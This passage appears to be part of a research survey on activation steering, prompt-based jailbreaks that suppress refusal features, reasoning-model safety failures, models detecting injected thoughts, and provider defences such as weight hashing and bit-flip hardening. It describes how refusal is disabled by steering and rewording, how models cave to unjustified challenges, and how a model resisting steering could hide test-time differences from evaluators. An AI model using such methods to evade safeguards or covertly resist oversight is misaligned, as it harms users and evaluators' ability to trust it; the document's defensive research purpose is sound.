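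### The search for a matching prompt

The experiments used three open-weight models with 0.5 to 1 billion weights, none of them a reasoning model. Mishra and colleagues steered them with one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. They then ran an algorithm that works backwards from activations to text by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it found no match even for the first token.

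When the researchers made the algorithm use the nearest tokens, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, and the model responded to it as usual, for example by refusing.

That search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tested a known type of long prompt that can overcome refusal. As they lengthened it, the model began to comply, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. Some of that distance may come from the extra text, which would change the activations whatever it contained. Even so, the model reached similar behaviour through a different internal state.

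### A different state can give the same behaviour

An exact match is a very strict test. Earlier work that the proof builds on shows that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. "What is 2 + 2?" and "What's 2 + 2?" therefore put a model into different states, even though it answers 4 both times. The theorem doesn't establish whether a prompt could come close to a steered state, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work, or whether it could cause the same failure without coming close.

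Their comparison of attacks shows that the theorem offers little protection in practice. They tested a very simple text-based attack using 572 harmful requests. Six ordinary models failed to refuse 77% to almost 100% of the time, compared with 98% to 100% under steering. A seventh model had undergone latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. It refused every time under the text-based attack but only 9% of the time under steering.

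These rates come from a search for typical refusal phrases, so a useless answer without such a phrase counted as a successful attack. Some of the smaller models also failed to refuse about half the requests without any attack.

The seventh model supports Mishra and colleagues' main recommendation, that evaluators should report weaknesses to steering and to prompts separately. A successful steering attack doesn't prove that a prompt would work. But the theorem doesn't rule out harmful prompts, and resisting one simple attack is weak evidence that a model would resist a persistent attacker.

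### Treating a prompt as steering

Two other papers start from the prompt and ask whether steering can imitate it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compare a model's activations on the same response with and without an extra instruction in the prompt:

activations with the instruction = activations without it + Δ

In this sense every instruction steers the model, with Δ as the steering, but Δ varies greatly from token to token. When Heyman and Vandeputte instructed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to be sycophantic, the instruction changed its activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at the same strength at every token. Steering that imitated a prompt by varying its strength worked better than existing steering methods on three benchmarks, and compared well with prompting on two of them.

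Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that an exact match is possible in one small part of a model. An attention head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens it can see. If token j has weight aⱼ and contributes the information vⱼ, the output is

Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Adding a token p to the prompt adds one term to each sum. Steering an existing token t gives the same output if t takes over the work of both tokens, with a new weight and a new contribution:

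a′ = aₜ + aₚ

v′ = (aₜvₜ + aₚvₚ) / (aₜ + aₚ)

If t originally has a weight of 3 and p a weight of 1, the steered token needs a weight of 4 and a contribution that is three quarters t's and one quarter p's. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists if some change to t can alter the attention it receives but not its contribution.

The proof covers a single head and holds everything else in the model fixed. The vector also depends on the token being processed, so a vector built for one token may fit the next less well. In tests on a 7-billion-weight model, the match generally got worse as the researchers lengthened the prompt or steered more tokens. Zhu and Zhu say they haven't shown that prompting and steering are equivalent when a model writes freely.

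This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' work. Someone can design a vector that reproduces a prompt's effect on one head, but there is almost surely no prompt that reproduces the state a given steering vector produces. Even in Zhu and Zhu's construction, only the head's output matches, and the steered token itself holds values that probably no prompt would give it. Steering can make every change that a prompt makes and many others, so a defence against prompts may fail against someone with direct access.

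Zhu and Zhu's experiments also show that steering can continue to affect a response after it stops, as a prompt does. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights on five tasks, including refusing harmful requests. Steering for one to five tokens often had much of the effect of steering the whole response. In some tests, it still influenced the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu don't know whether the model's activations or its own earlier text carried the effect forward.

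### How rewording weakens a compliance check

Much of the research on compliance checks goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controlled whether it refused. Removing that direction made chat models comply with harmful requests they would normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

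Later work complicated this account. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of the main findings: many different directions can control refusal, and models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A compliance check can therefore fail either because the model doesn't represent the request as harmful or because it does but complies anyway.

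Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, examined individual features in the model's activations to see what happens to the check when a prompt gets past it. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt, usually because the prompt contains nothing that would activate them. But a feature can also be inactive because other features are suppressing it, and a tool that covers only active features can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

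Swain and Dutta identified features that refusal depends on and ranked them by a score that combines how much refusal depends on each feature, how strongly the input drives it, and how strongly other features suppress it. They compared refused requests with rewordings of the same requests that got harmful answers. The table shows the results for the three instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Suppression of the top-ranked feature | Change in its activation | Features whose activation fell, out of ten |
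|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.0 times as strong | −80% | 8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.3 times as strong | −33% | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 times as strong | −60% | 6 |

The effect was clearest in the highest-ranked features. Further down the ranking it was much noisier, and several features became more active after rewording.

Some of the decline may be an artefact of how Swain and Dutta selected requests. For each feature, they chose refused requests on which it was especially active, so almost any rewording was likely to reduce its activation. A comparison with reworded requests that the model still refused would show how much of the decline is specific to successful attacks.

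A second experiment gives better evidence that suppression matters. Swain and Dutta left the prompts unchanged and strengthened the features that suppress each safety feature. At the strongest setting, the safety features lost 42% of their activation on average, and the model complied with 29% of the requests it had previously refused. Strengthening random features from the same layers by the same amount reversed only 5% of refusals. So a prompt can weaken a check by acting on the features the check depends on, even though it can't reproduce a steered state exactly.

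Reversing the damage was harder. Restoring a single feature to its earlier level rarely brought refusal back, probably because refusal depends on several features. A defender would therefore have to protect or restore a group of them.

Suppressed features may be more useful for detection. A classifier that used Swain and Dutta's measurements separated harmless requests from harmful ones with a score of 0.79 in one model and 0.72 in another. The refusal direction scored 0.55 and 0.45 on the same task, close to guessing. But the models had refused all the harmful requests in this test, so the results don't show how well the classifier would detect the reworded requests that succeeded, which are the ones a provider would most need to catch.

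### The refusal cliff

A reasoning model can also start towards a refusal in its reasoning and then not refuse in its answer. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a probe trained to predict refusal from a model's activations, and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In several models with weak safety training, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the reasoning and stayed about as high as in well-trained models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, the fixed text that marks the end of the reasoning. Well-trained models showed little or no drop.

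Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models intend to refuse until something suppresses the intention. The probe alone can't establish this. Its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may partly have learned to detect harmful content. In that case, a high score during the reasoning would show only that the model was processing harmful content, not that it planned to refuse.

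An ablation experiment supports their explanation better. A small group of attention heads lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning, and disabling about 3% of heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Disabling heads restored a check here, whereas it broke one in Lee and colleagues' number-puzzle model. Yin and colleagues don't recommend disabling heads as a practical defence, because it can damage other abilities and requires changes to the software that runs the model.

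They propose further training on the examples with the largest drop. They selected 700 of about 40,000 safety examples and used them to train two distilled models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The rate of harmful answers fell from 19–38% to 3–6%, depending on the model and the test. Training on the full set reduced it further, to 1–2.5%, but lowered accuracy slightly more on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The selection method requires access to activations, so a provider could use it on its own models but an outside evaluator usually couldn't.

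The reasoning text seems to contribute to the problem. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that four Qwen3 models gave more harmful answers with reasoning on than off. The rate rose from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-weight model and by 6 to 8 percentage points in the other three. Ri and colleagues had found that switching reasoning on or off usually did not change whether a model refused. Both findings can be true, since a change in one response out of seven would leave most outcomes the same but still be a serious loss of safety.

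Yan and colleagues also examined activations in the 4-billion-weight model. With reasoning on, harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart in the activations, but the signals for refusing and complying overlapped during the reasoning. This again suggests that the model can detect a harmful request without refusing it. But this may not be the same failure as the refusal cliff, because Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff in the Qwen3 reasoning model they tested.

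### Inputs that make a model check too much

There is less evidence on how prompts affect checks on correctness. The clearest effect is a conspicuous failure in which the model keeps reconsidering its answer or repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. *When Reasoning Goes Astray* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested inputs that cause this in five reasoning models with accessible activations.

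They sorted the models' responses into four states: answering directly, useful reflection, excessive reflection and looping. They then trained a classifier to identify the state from measures of the model's attention, such as how it is divided between the prompt and the text written so far. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on average. But the inputs for each state came largely from different datasets, so the classifier may sometimes have detected the type of question instead of the state of the reasoning.

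The warning signs often appeared well before any repetition. In one group of successful attacks, repetition began after about 4,450 tokens on average, but the classifier's confidence that there was a problem reached 50% after about 450. Waiting for 90% confidence would have been too late in two of the three groups where a comparison was possible. An operator who acts at 50% gets more time but risks interrupting useful work.

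The proposed defence shifts the model's attention back towards its normal pattern when the classifier detects trouble. It lowered the average rate of looping in attacked responses from 37.0% to 27.2%, but an operator would still need a length limit. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 0.8 points in one model and rose in the other four, so the defence appears to do little harm.

These inputs make a model check its work repeatedly without progress, but the study doesn't show that they damage its ability to recognise a right answer. The model might recognise one and still keep checking, much as the reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* kept rechecking answers that a probe could already identify as correct.

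### Inputs that make a model abandon a right answer

A prompt can also make a model replace a right answer with a wrong one, which may look to the user like a successful correction. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked nine reasoning models 700 multiple-choice questions. They challenged each correct answer eight times without giving real evidence against it.

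Eight of the nine models were more consistent than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, on a measure that penalises early mistakes most heavily. The reasoning models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS changed its answer at least once on 30 of the 621 questions it had answered correctly, or about 5%. Claude 4.5 did so on 347 of 664, or 52%, although it often returned to the right answer later. Newer models have replaced most of the nine, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

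The researchers added the model's confidence in each answer to the conversation, a defence that had worked on models without reasoning training, but it didn't help. Average confidence was about 94% and barely differed between right and wrong answers, with a score of 0.57 for telling them apart. In GPT-5.1, inserting random confidence values worked slightly better than inserting the real ones, but the differences were under one percentage point and could be noise.

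Li and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. Probes on activations have done better, at least on problems like those in their training data. A provider might therefore be able to use probes to detect an unjustified change of answer that those probabilities don't reveal, though Li and colleagues didn't test this.

A changed answer also does not show that a check has stopped working. Theron found that models respond to doubt from outside whether or not it is justified, so a model might abandon a right answer because its check gives too much weight to the user's objection. Or the model might still register the original answer as correct but give way anyway, just as models seem to comply with requests they recognise as harmful. Researchers could distinguish these cases by applying a correctness probe before and after each challenge.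 If the probe still rated the original answer as right after the model had dropped it, the provider could act on that signal. If the rating fell too, the provider would need a check outside the model.

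## Can a model notice that its state was altered, and does that help?

A language model can sometimes notice that someone has altered its activations, but noticing doesn't necessarily help it give the right answer. Detecting, reporting and resisting a change are separate abilities. A model detects the change if something in its later computation responds to it, reports the change if its output mentions it, and resists the change if it still behaves roughly as it would have without the change. A report lets someone intervene, and resistance makes intervention less urgent. Detection without either helps only an operator who can read it from the activations.

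### Recovering from steering

Llama-3.3-70B recovered from irrelevant steering far more often than the four smaller models that McKenzie and colleagues tested, but only in 3.8% of responses. The tasks were requests for explanations, such as how to organise a closet. An AI judge scored each attempt out of 100, and the researchers adjusted the steering for each topic so that first attempts averaged about 30. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses, and about half of the new attempts were better. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 responses, so the steering must have caused the restarts.

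Some recoveries were incomplete. When the model returned from body positions to probability, its second attempt scored 75 and still mentioned Snell's law, an irrelevant formula from optics.

A prompt can make recovery more common. When the model was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, it restarted in 31.7% of responses and recovered in 14.8%. About half of the restarts succeeded with or without this instruction, so the prompt made the model try to correct itself more often without making its attempts more likely to succeed. Similarly, an 8-billion-parameter model restarted more often after fine-tuning on artificial examples of self-correction, but the share of restarts that helped stayed about the same.

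The ability depends partly on particular features. McKenzie and colleagues ablated 26 features associated with self-correction, and the recovery rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, or about 50 fewer recoveries in nearly 4,900 responses. Ablating randomly chosen comparable features gave a rate of 4.2%, a rise small enough to be chance. However, about half of the 26 features were more active when a response was on topic, so they aren't simply detectors of drift. Nearly three quarters of the recoveries also remained without them.

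### What makes the model change course

A model that stops and admits a mistake may have detected the steering, or it may just have read its own text and seen that it was off-topic. To find out, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model, without steering, off-topic openings it had written under steering, as the start of its own response. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In comparable responses under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The visible text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering makes the model less likely to attempt one and worse at carrying it out.

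It is harder to explain why the model then stays on topic, because the steering continues at every token. The on-topic text it has just written might be enough to keep it there. McKenzie and colleagues tested this on 447 recoveries with a simpler measure of relevance. Steered text scored 8.7 with nothing before it and 30.4 after an on-topic passage, while the text the model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5. An on-topic passage therefore accounts for a little under half of the gain (21.8 of 45.8 points).

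The rest might come from the wording of the correction, which could be a stronger reminder than an ordinary passage, or from some internal mechanism that the correction triggers. Selection may also contribute. All 447 cases were recoveries, so the highest score comes from text that a judge had already found to be an improvement.

A model would probably recover less often from an attack on its self-checking than from being steered towards these irrelevant topics. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out the more abstract features where they could, because models struggle to recognise abstract steering as abnormal. Steering a model towards accepting answers is abstract too. It also leaves little for the model to notice when it rereads its work, because a wrong sum followed by "this works" looks much like a right one. The researchers list safety-related steering, such as steering towards harmful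 content, as an open question.

### Training a model to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to detect whether someone had injected a concept into their activations and to identify the concept. They expected this to be learnable because steering shifts the activations in a consistent direction, which a detector can look for.

Suppose the activations for a given kind of prompt vary around an average μ in a bell-shaped pattern, and the matrix Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. Steering adds αv, as before. If the detector knows v, the best test is to calculate

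s = vᵀΣ⁻¹(h' − μ)

Here h' is the activation that the detector observes, whether or not anyone has steered the model. Without steering, s averages zero. With steering it averages αvᵀΣ⁻¹v. Its standard deviation is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) in both cases, and dividing the shift by this gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The term Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the activations normally vary little, so an injection of a given size is easier to detect in those directions. For example, a vector of length 1 might be injected with a strength of 4. If the activations normally have a standard deviation of 2 in that direction, the ratio is 2, and a detector with its threshold halfway between the two averages gets 16% of cases wrong. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the ratio is 8, and the detector gets about 3 in 100,000 cases wrong.

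The formula predicts that detection improves sharply once the steering is strong enough. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate rose from 0% at a steering strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. The weakest model detected only 43.3%. No model reported an injection in the trials without one.

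Their success depended on the vectors resembling those used in training. The researchers calculated new vectors for Gemma by several other methods and measured how closely each matched the training vectors in direction, with 1 meaning an exact match. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of the vectors that scored about 0.7 or above, but no more than 9% of those that scored below 0.3, although all the vectors were the same size.

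The unfamiliar vectors may still have been detectable in principle. The formula assumes a detector that is given the vector, whereas the model had learned to recognise one family of vectors. It had also learned to answer "no" when the researchers injected random noise. That is reasonable in a test of concept recognition, but an operator looking for tampering would want the model to report noise too. Such a detector gives little assurance against an attacker who can choose the vector.

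Training also reduced the models' general ability, most of all in Gemma. The researchers could preserve more of Gemma's ability by applying only part of the trained change to its weights, but this weakened detection.

| Share of the trained change applied | Injections detected | General knowledge score | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 73.9% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 43% | 70.9% | 78.1% |
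| 70% | 77% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| 90% | 100% | 58.0% | 33.2% |
| All | 95% | 51.1% | 13.0% |

Fonseca Rivera and Africa call the 90% setting favourable because it keeps full detection and recovers some ability. But the model still gets two thirds of school maths problems wrong, compared with fewer than one in five before. The Qwen models lost less ability.

### Why detection brought no resistance

The trained models were easier to steer than the originals. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five of them 150 factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. Averaged over six steering strengths, the share of questions on which the steering succeeded rose by 4.3 percentage points in Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest increase, and by 25.4 points in Gemma, the largest.

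Detection training also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of a set of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. Under the strongest steering towards compliance, it complied with 19% before the training and 55% after it. Most of that 36-point gap was therefore present without steering, but steering also raised compliance more in the trained model (32 points) than in the original (18 points).

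Fonseca Rivera and Africa offer two explanations. One is that detection and answering use separate pathways, so the signal the model derives from the injected vector produces a report but isn't fed back to cancel the vector's effect on the answer. The other is that fine-tuning weakened the models by overwriting some of what they relied on to recall facts and refuse harmful requests.

The evidence for damage is fairly strong. Gemma lost the most general ability and also had the largest rise in steering success. Models that were better at detecting injections didn't consistently keep more of their resistance to steering. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 85.5% of injections and became only slightly easier to steer, while a DeepSeek model that detected 50% became 12.6 points easier to steer. Harmful answers also rose without steering, when there was nothing to detect, so a failure to act on detection can't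 explain that rise.

Some of the increase on factual questions also comes from how the researchers counted successful steering. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, and incoherent answers didn't count as successes. The trained model stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The original therefore scored as more resistant, but often because its answers were incoherent. An operator may still prefer incoherent answers, because they are easier to notice than fluent wrong ones.

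Comparing the detection-trained models with models fine-tuned just as heavily on an unrelated task would help determine how much of the lost resistance is specific to detection training. The results already show that knowing about an intervention doesn't automatically lead a model to correct for it.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest training models directly to give correct answers despite injected vectors. Such training may offer only limited protection, since the model that Mishra, Khashabi and Liu tested after training with disturbed activations still refused only 9% of harmful requests under steering. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) describes another way to train models for resistance, but it defends against hostile prompts and instructions hidden in documents, not direct changes to activations.

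### Asking a model about injected thoughts

Lindsey tested Claude models that had no special training in detection, but told them in the prompt that a researcher might inject a "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time. A report counted only if the model made it before writing the injected word, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

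In some failures, the model denied the injection in an answer that showed its effects. After an injection of "ocean", Opus 4.1 answered that it detected no injected thought and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random vectors were harder to detect than concepts. They had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 out of 100.

What the model was asked also mattered. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 responses suggested awareness of the injected concept. Users don't normally ask a deployed model about injected thoughts, so an operator who wanted to use this ability would have to ask separately.

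The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, but 100 trials are too few to show that the ability would work as a practical alarm. A model with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still raise none in 100 trials more than a third of the time. Suppose someone tampers with one response in 10,000, and the model reports tampering in 20% of those responses and 1% of normal ones. In a million responses, it would report 20 real cases and about 10,000 false ones. The operator couldn't investigate every alarm, although a sudden rise on one server might still be informative.

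### Noticing something unusual

A model might answer "yes" to Lindsey's question because the injection makes it more likely to say yes to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports this bias in small models, tested with questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey ran a similar check on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, also found no increase on factual questions whose correct answer was no. The bias therefore doesn't explain every positive result.

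A model that notices an injection often can't identify the injected concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections and only 9% of random ones, but named the concept in 3.3% of trials. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found a similar gap in two much larger models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best injection points, the models reported 54% and 32% of injections, respectively, in coherent responses, but they never named the right concept in more than 14%.

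When Qwen3-235B named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever concept the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance and then makes up its content. In a further test, they made the injected word appear as the model's own earlier reply. This improved naming of the concept more than detection of the injection, which suggests that naming and detection use different mechanisms.

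Some of the detections are doubtful too. When researchers injected the vector at some points in Qwen3-235B, the model was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at a point where it did better, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands. It still reported injections more often than it made these false claims, so it seems to have a real ability to detect them, though it also seems quite suggestible.

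A model can detect that something is unusual without identifying altered activations as the cause. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) also tested prompts that told the model to be obsessed with a topic, without altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could often tell injections into their activations from normal trials, but they also reported many of these prompts as injections. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, altered activations and no intervention, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

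Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be sensitive to something irregular, and that this isn't evidence of introspection in a strong sense. They give the example of a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections reliably without any interesting self-monitoring, and that would be good enough for security. The more serious problem for an operator is that unusual but harmless prompts could set off the same alarm as tampering.

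### A signal that doesn't reach the answer

A model's answers can fail to reflect what its activations contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed an earlier part of a conversation. They stopped the injection before asking the model whether it had detected one, so any trace had to come from the information the model had stored about the earlier text. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a researcher who read only the answers would have seen almost no sign of detection.

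The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one. When they converted activations from intermediate layers into word probabilities, they found a much stronger signal, which faded in the last few layers.

The same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would score 50%. An operator therefore can't assume that a prompt that helps one model will help another. With the Qwen model, a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" often worked better than an accurate description of the experiment. But a model could answer that question just because the injected concept was still influencing it, without recognising that anyone had interfered.

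*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026) proposes a circuit that could produce this pattern. In Gemma3-27B, a group of "gate" features promotes the answer "no" by default. An injection activates many other features, each carrying weak evidence that something has changed. Together these features suppress the gates, and if the suppression is strong enough, the model can answer "yes". When the researchers returned the gate features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Some detection remained, so these gates are probably only part of the mechanism.

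The ability to detect injections appears to come from training after the initial text prediction stage. The base version of Gemma output "yes" in roughly 40% of trials, with or without an injection. In another model whose intermediate versions are public, useful detection appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Later training may also teach models to deny having internal states. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. As a defence, this would be self-defeating because it also weakens the compliance check. A small trained addition to the activations worked better, improving detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without false alarms.

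### Checks that run on an altered state

A model's check on its own state can fail because it relies on the same activations that someone has altered. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended and gave a reason for it. The model's judgment of whether it meant what it wrote seems to depend on its earlier activations. This could help it detect forged text, but not if the forger can also change those activations.

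Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, reports 24 attempts in which a 7-billion-parameter model ran self-checks on an altered state. None recovered the user's true request. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the result is consistent with a common-cause failure, in which the same alteration causes the error and undermines the check.

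These experiments altered activations without changing the weights or, in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's case, after training had finished. They therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could notice a change to its weights. Someone who edits the weights may also edit whatever the model would use to notice the change, and the model has no unaltered copy of itself for comparison. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results suggest that a model also couldn't tell whether its weights or its activations had been altered. When they falsely told the Qwen model that they had fine-tuned its weights, it detected their injections about as well as when they told it the truth.

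### Steering by developers

Resistance to steering would also hinder developers who steer models for good reasons, as Mittal, Anand and colleagues did when they tried to make small models respect workplace values. McKenzie and colleagues warn that a model cannot distinguish helpful steering from an attack. Both add a vector to the same residual stream, and nothing in the vector shows who added it.

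The conflict is sharpest in safety testing. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use, so some evaluators try to suppress this recognition by steering. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering reduced a model's ability to tell tests from deployment. Fonseca Rivera and Africa note that a model that detects such steering could adjust its behaviour, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn against assuming that models won't detect it. A model that resists steering could undo part of it without mentioning this in its output, and the evaluators would then mistake its test behaviour for its normal behaviour.

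## What can protect a model that a provider runs?

A provider holds the model's weights, runs the servers and can log every request, so it can use tools outside the model to check all three for tampering, without relying on the model to notice it. Many of these tools cost little, but most cover only one or two of the routes an attacker might take.

### Checking the weights

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the hash changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The developer signs the hash of the finished weights with a private key, and each server recalculates the hash and checks it against the signature before loading the file. This catches a file that someone swapped or edited in storage or on its way to the provider. It doesn't help if the attacker can also sign files,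 can disable the program that checks them, or altered the weights before the developer signed.

A check at loading time can't catch later changes either. As *SILK* (2026) points out, a running chip keeps moving weights, activations and other values through memory, and a fault can corrupt them. *SILK* describes checking circuits for chips that run heavily compressed models. The circuits verify data while the model runs, using short authentication codes calculated from the data and a secret key. If each code covers a large block, the chip has fewer codes to move, but it must wait longer for verification or start computing with data it may have to discard.

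In a test on a model with 0.5 billion weights, *SILK* added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a more standard method. Its checking circuits were 28% larger.

A provider can use software to rehash the weights in memory at intervals and compare the result with the original hash, even on GPUs it already owns and can't add circuits to. If a server does this every hour and handles ten requests a second, a weight altered at a random moment stays in use for half an hour on average, or about 18,000 responses. An intruder who controls the machine could also make the checking program report a match whatever the weights contain.

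### Faults outside the weights

A hash of a model's weights detects changes only to the weights, but the model's output also depends on its input and on what the server does while running it. An intruder can add a steering vector to the residual stream, or a user can send a prompt that weakens a check, without changing the hash.

Hashing the weights would also miss some accidental bugs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes such a bug in Anthropic's serving software, which kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. Some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, yet the bug went undetected for weeks.

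Servers also store the activations for text that begins many requests, such as the provider's standing instructions, so that they can process it once and reuse the result. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in these stored blocks of activations. The weights remain correct, but the damage grows with every request that reuses the block. The proposed defence hashes each block when the server stores it and again at each reuse. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and recomputes it from the weights.

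That defence covers faults that occur while the block is in storage. If someone was steering the model when the server computed the block, the server would store the altered activations with a valid hash.

### Making bit flips less harmful

A provider can also change how it stores the weights, so that a flipped bit does less damage. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, start from the fact that a layer multiplies weights by activations. If a fault changes a weight by Δw, and that weight multiplies an activation x, the error in the result is

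Δy = x Δw

A few activations in a language model are much larger than the rest, and a flip in a weight that multiplies one of them can ruin the output. Liu and Chen therefore spread the large activations over many positions. For activations X and weights W, they use the identity

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

Here Q is a kind of rotation, and Qᵀ reverses it. The provider builds Qᵀ into the stored weights once, and the server applies Q to the activations as the model runs. Apart from rounding, the layer gives the same result as before.

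Suppose an activation of 6 has three zeros beside it. Spreading it evenly over the four positions puts 3 in each. A flip that changes one weight by 2 then causes an error of 6 instead of 12. If the activation were spread over 1,024 positions, each would hold less than 0.2, and the error would be less than 0.4.

Liu and Chen measured the damage using perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting ordinary text. They counted a model as failed when its perplexity exceeded 100, well outside the normal range. When an attacker with access to the weights chose which bits to flip, eight unprotected models failed after 2 to 18 flips. With the rotation, two of them failed after 79 and 99 flips, and the other six were still working after 100. An attacker who also knew the details of the defence needed thousands of bit changes to recreate a particular failure that a single flip had caused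 without the rotation.

The protected models took 5.2% to 14.1% longer to read a prompt and 0.5% to 9.8% longer to produce each token, and needed less than 0.6% more storage. A rotation that other researchers designed for compressing models worked about as well in the five largest models, so providers that use it may already have some of this protection.

Liu and Chen also tested RADAR, a defence that keeps a signature for each group of 512 weights and suppresses any group whose signature no longer matches. They flipped 3 in every 10,000 bits at random, which put at least one flipped bit in about 70% of groups. All four models with RADAR failed in every one of 1,000 trials, while the unprotected models failed in at most 3.4%. The models with RADAR failed because it suppressed so many groups that it removed much of each model. Reloading the damaged groups from a clean copy would have been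 safer. So many faults at once are unrealistic, and Liu and Chen don't treat the result as a measure of how well RADAR detects errors.

The rotation protects only one kind of stored number, the 8-bit weights of the model's linear layers. It is also unclear how well it protects self-checking. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so a change that mainly affected the model's verdicts on its own work might hardly alter it. The rotation can't stop someone with write access from replacing the weights, and it does nothing against steering, because it preserves the effect of whatever enters the layer:

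((h + αv)Q)(QᵀW) = (h + αv)W

### Checking the arithmetic

A fault can spoil a calculation even when the weights are correct. Engineers have long used checksums to catch such errors in matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of a model's computing time. Suppose a layer has two rows of weights, (1, 2) and (3, 4), and receives the activations 5 and 6. The results are

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17

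3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

and they add up to 56. The chip can get the same total by adding the weights in each column first, which gives 4 and 6, and then calculating 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56. If a fault turns the 39 into 47, the results add up to 64, and the mismatch reveals the error.

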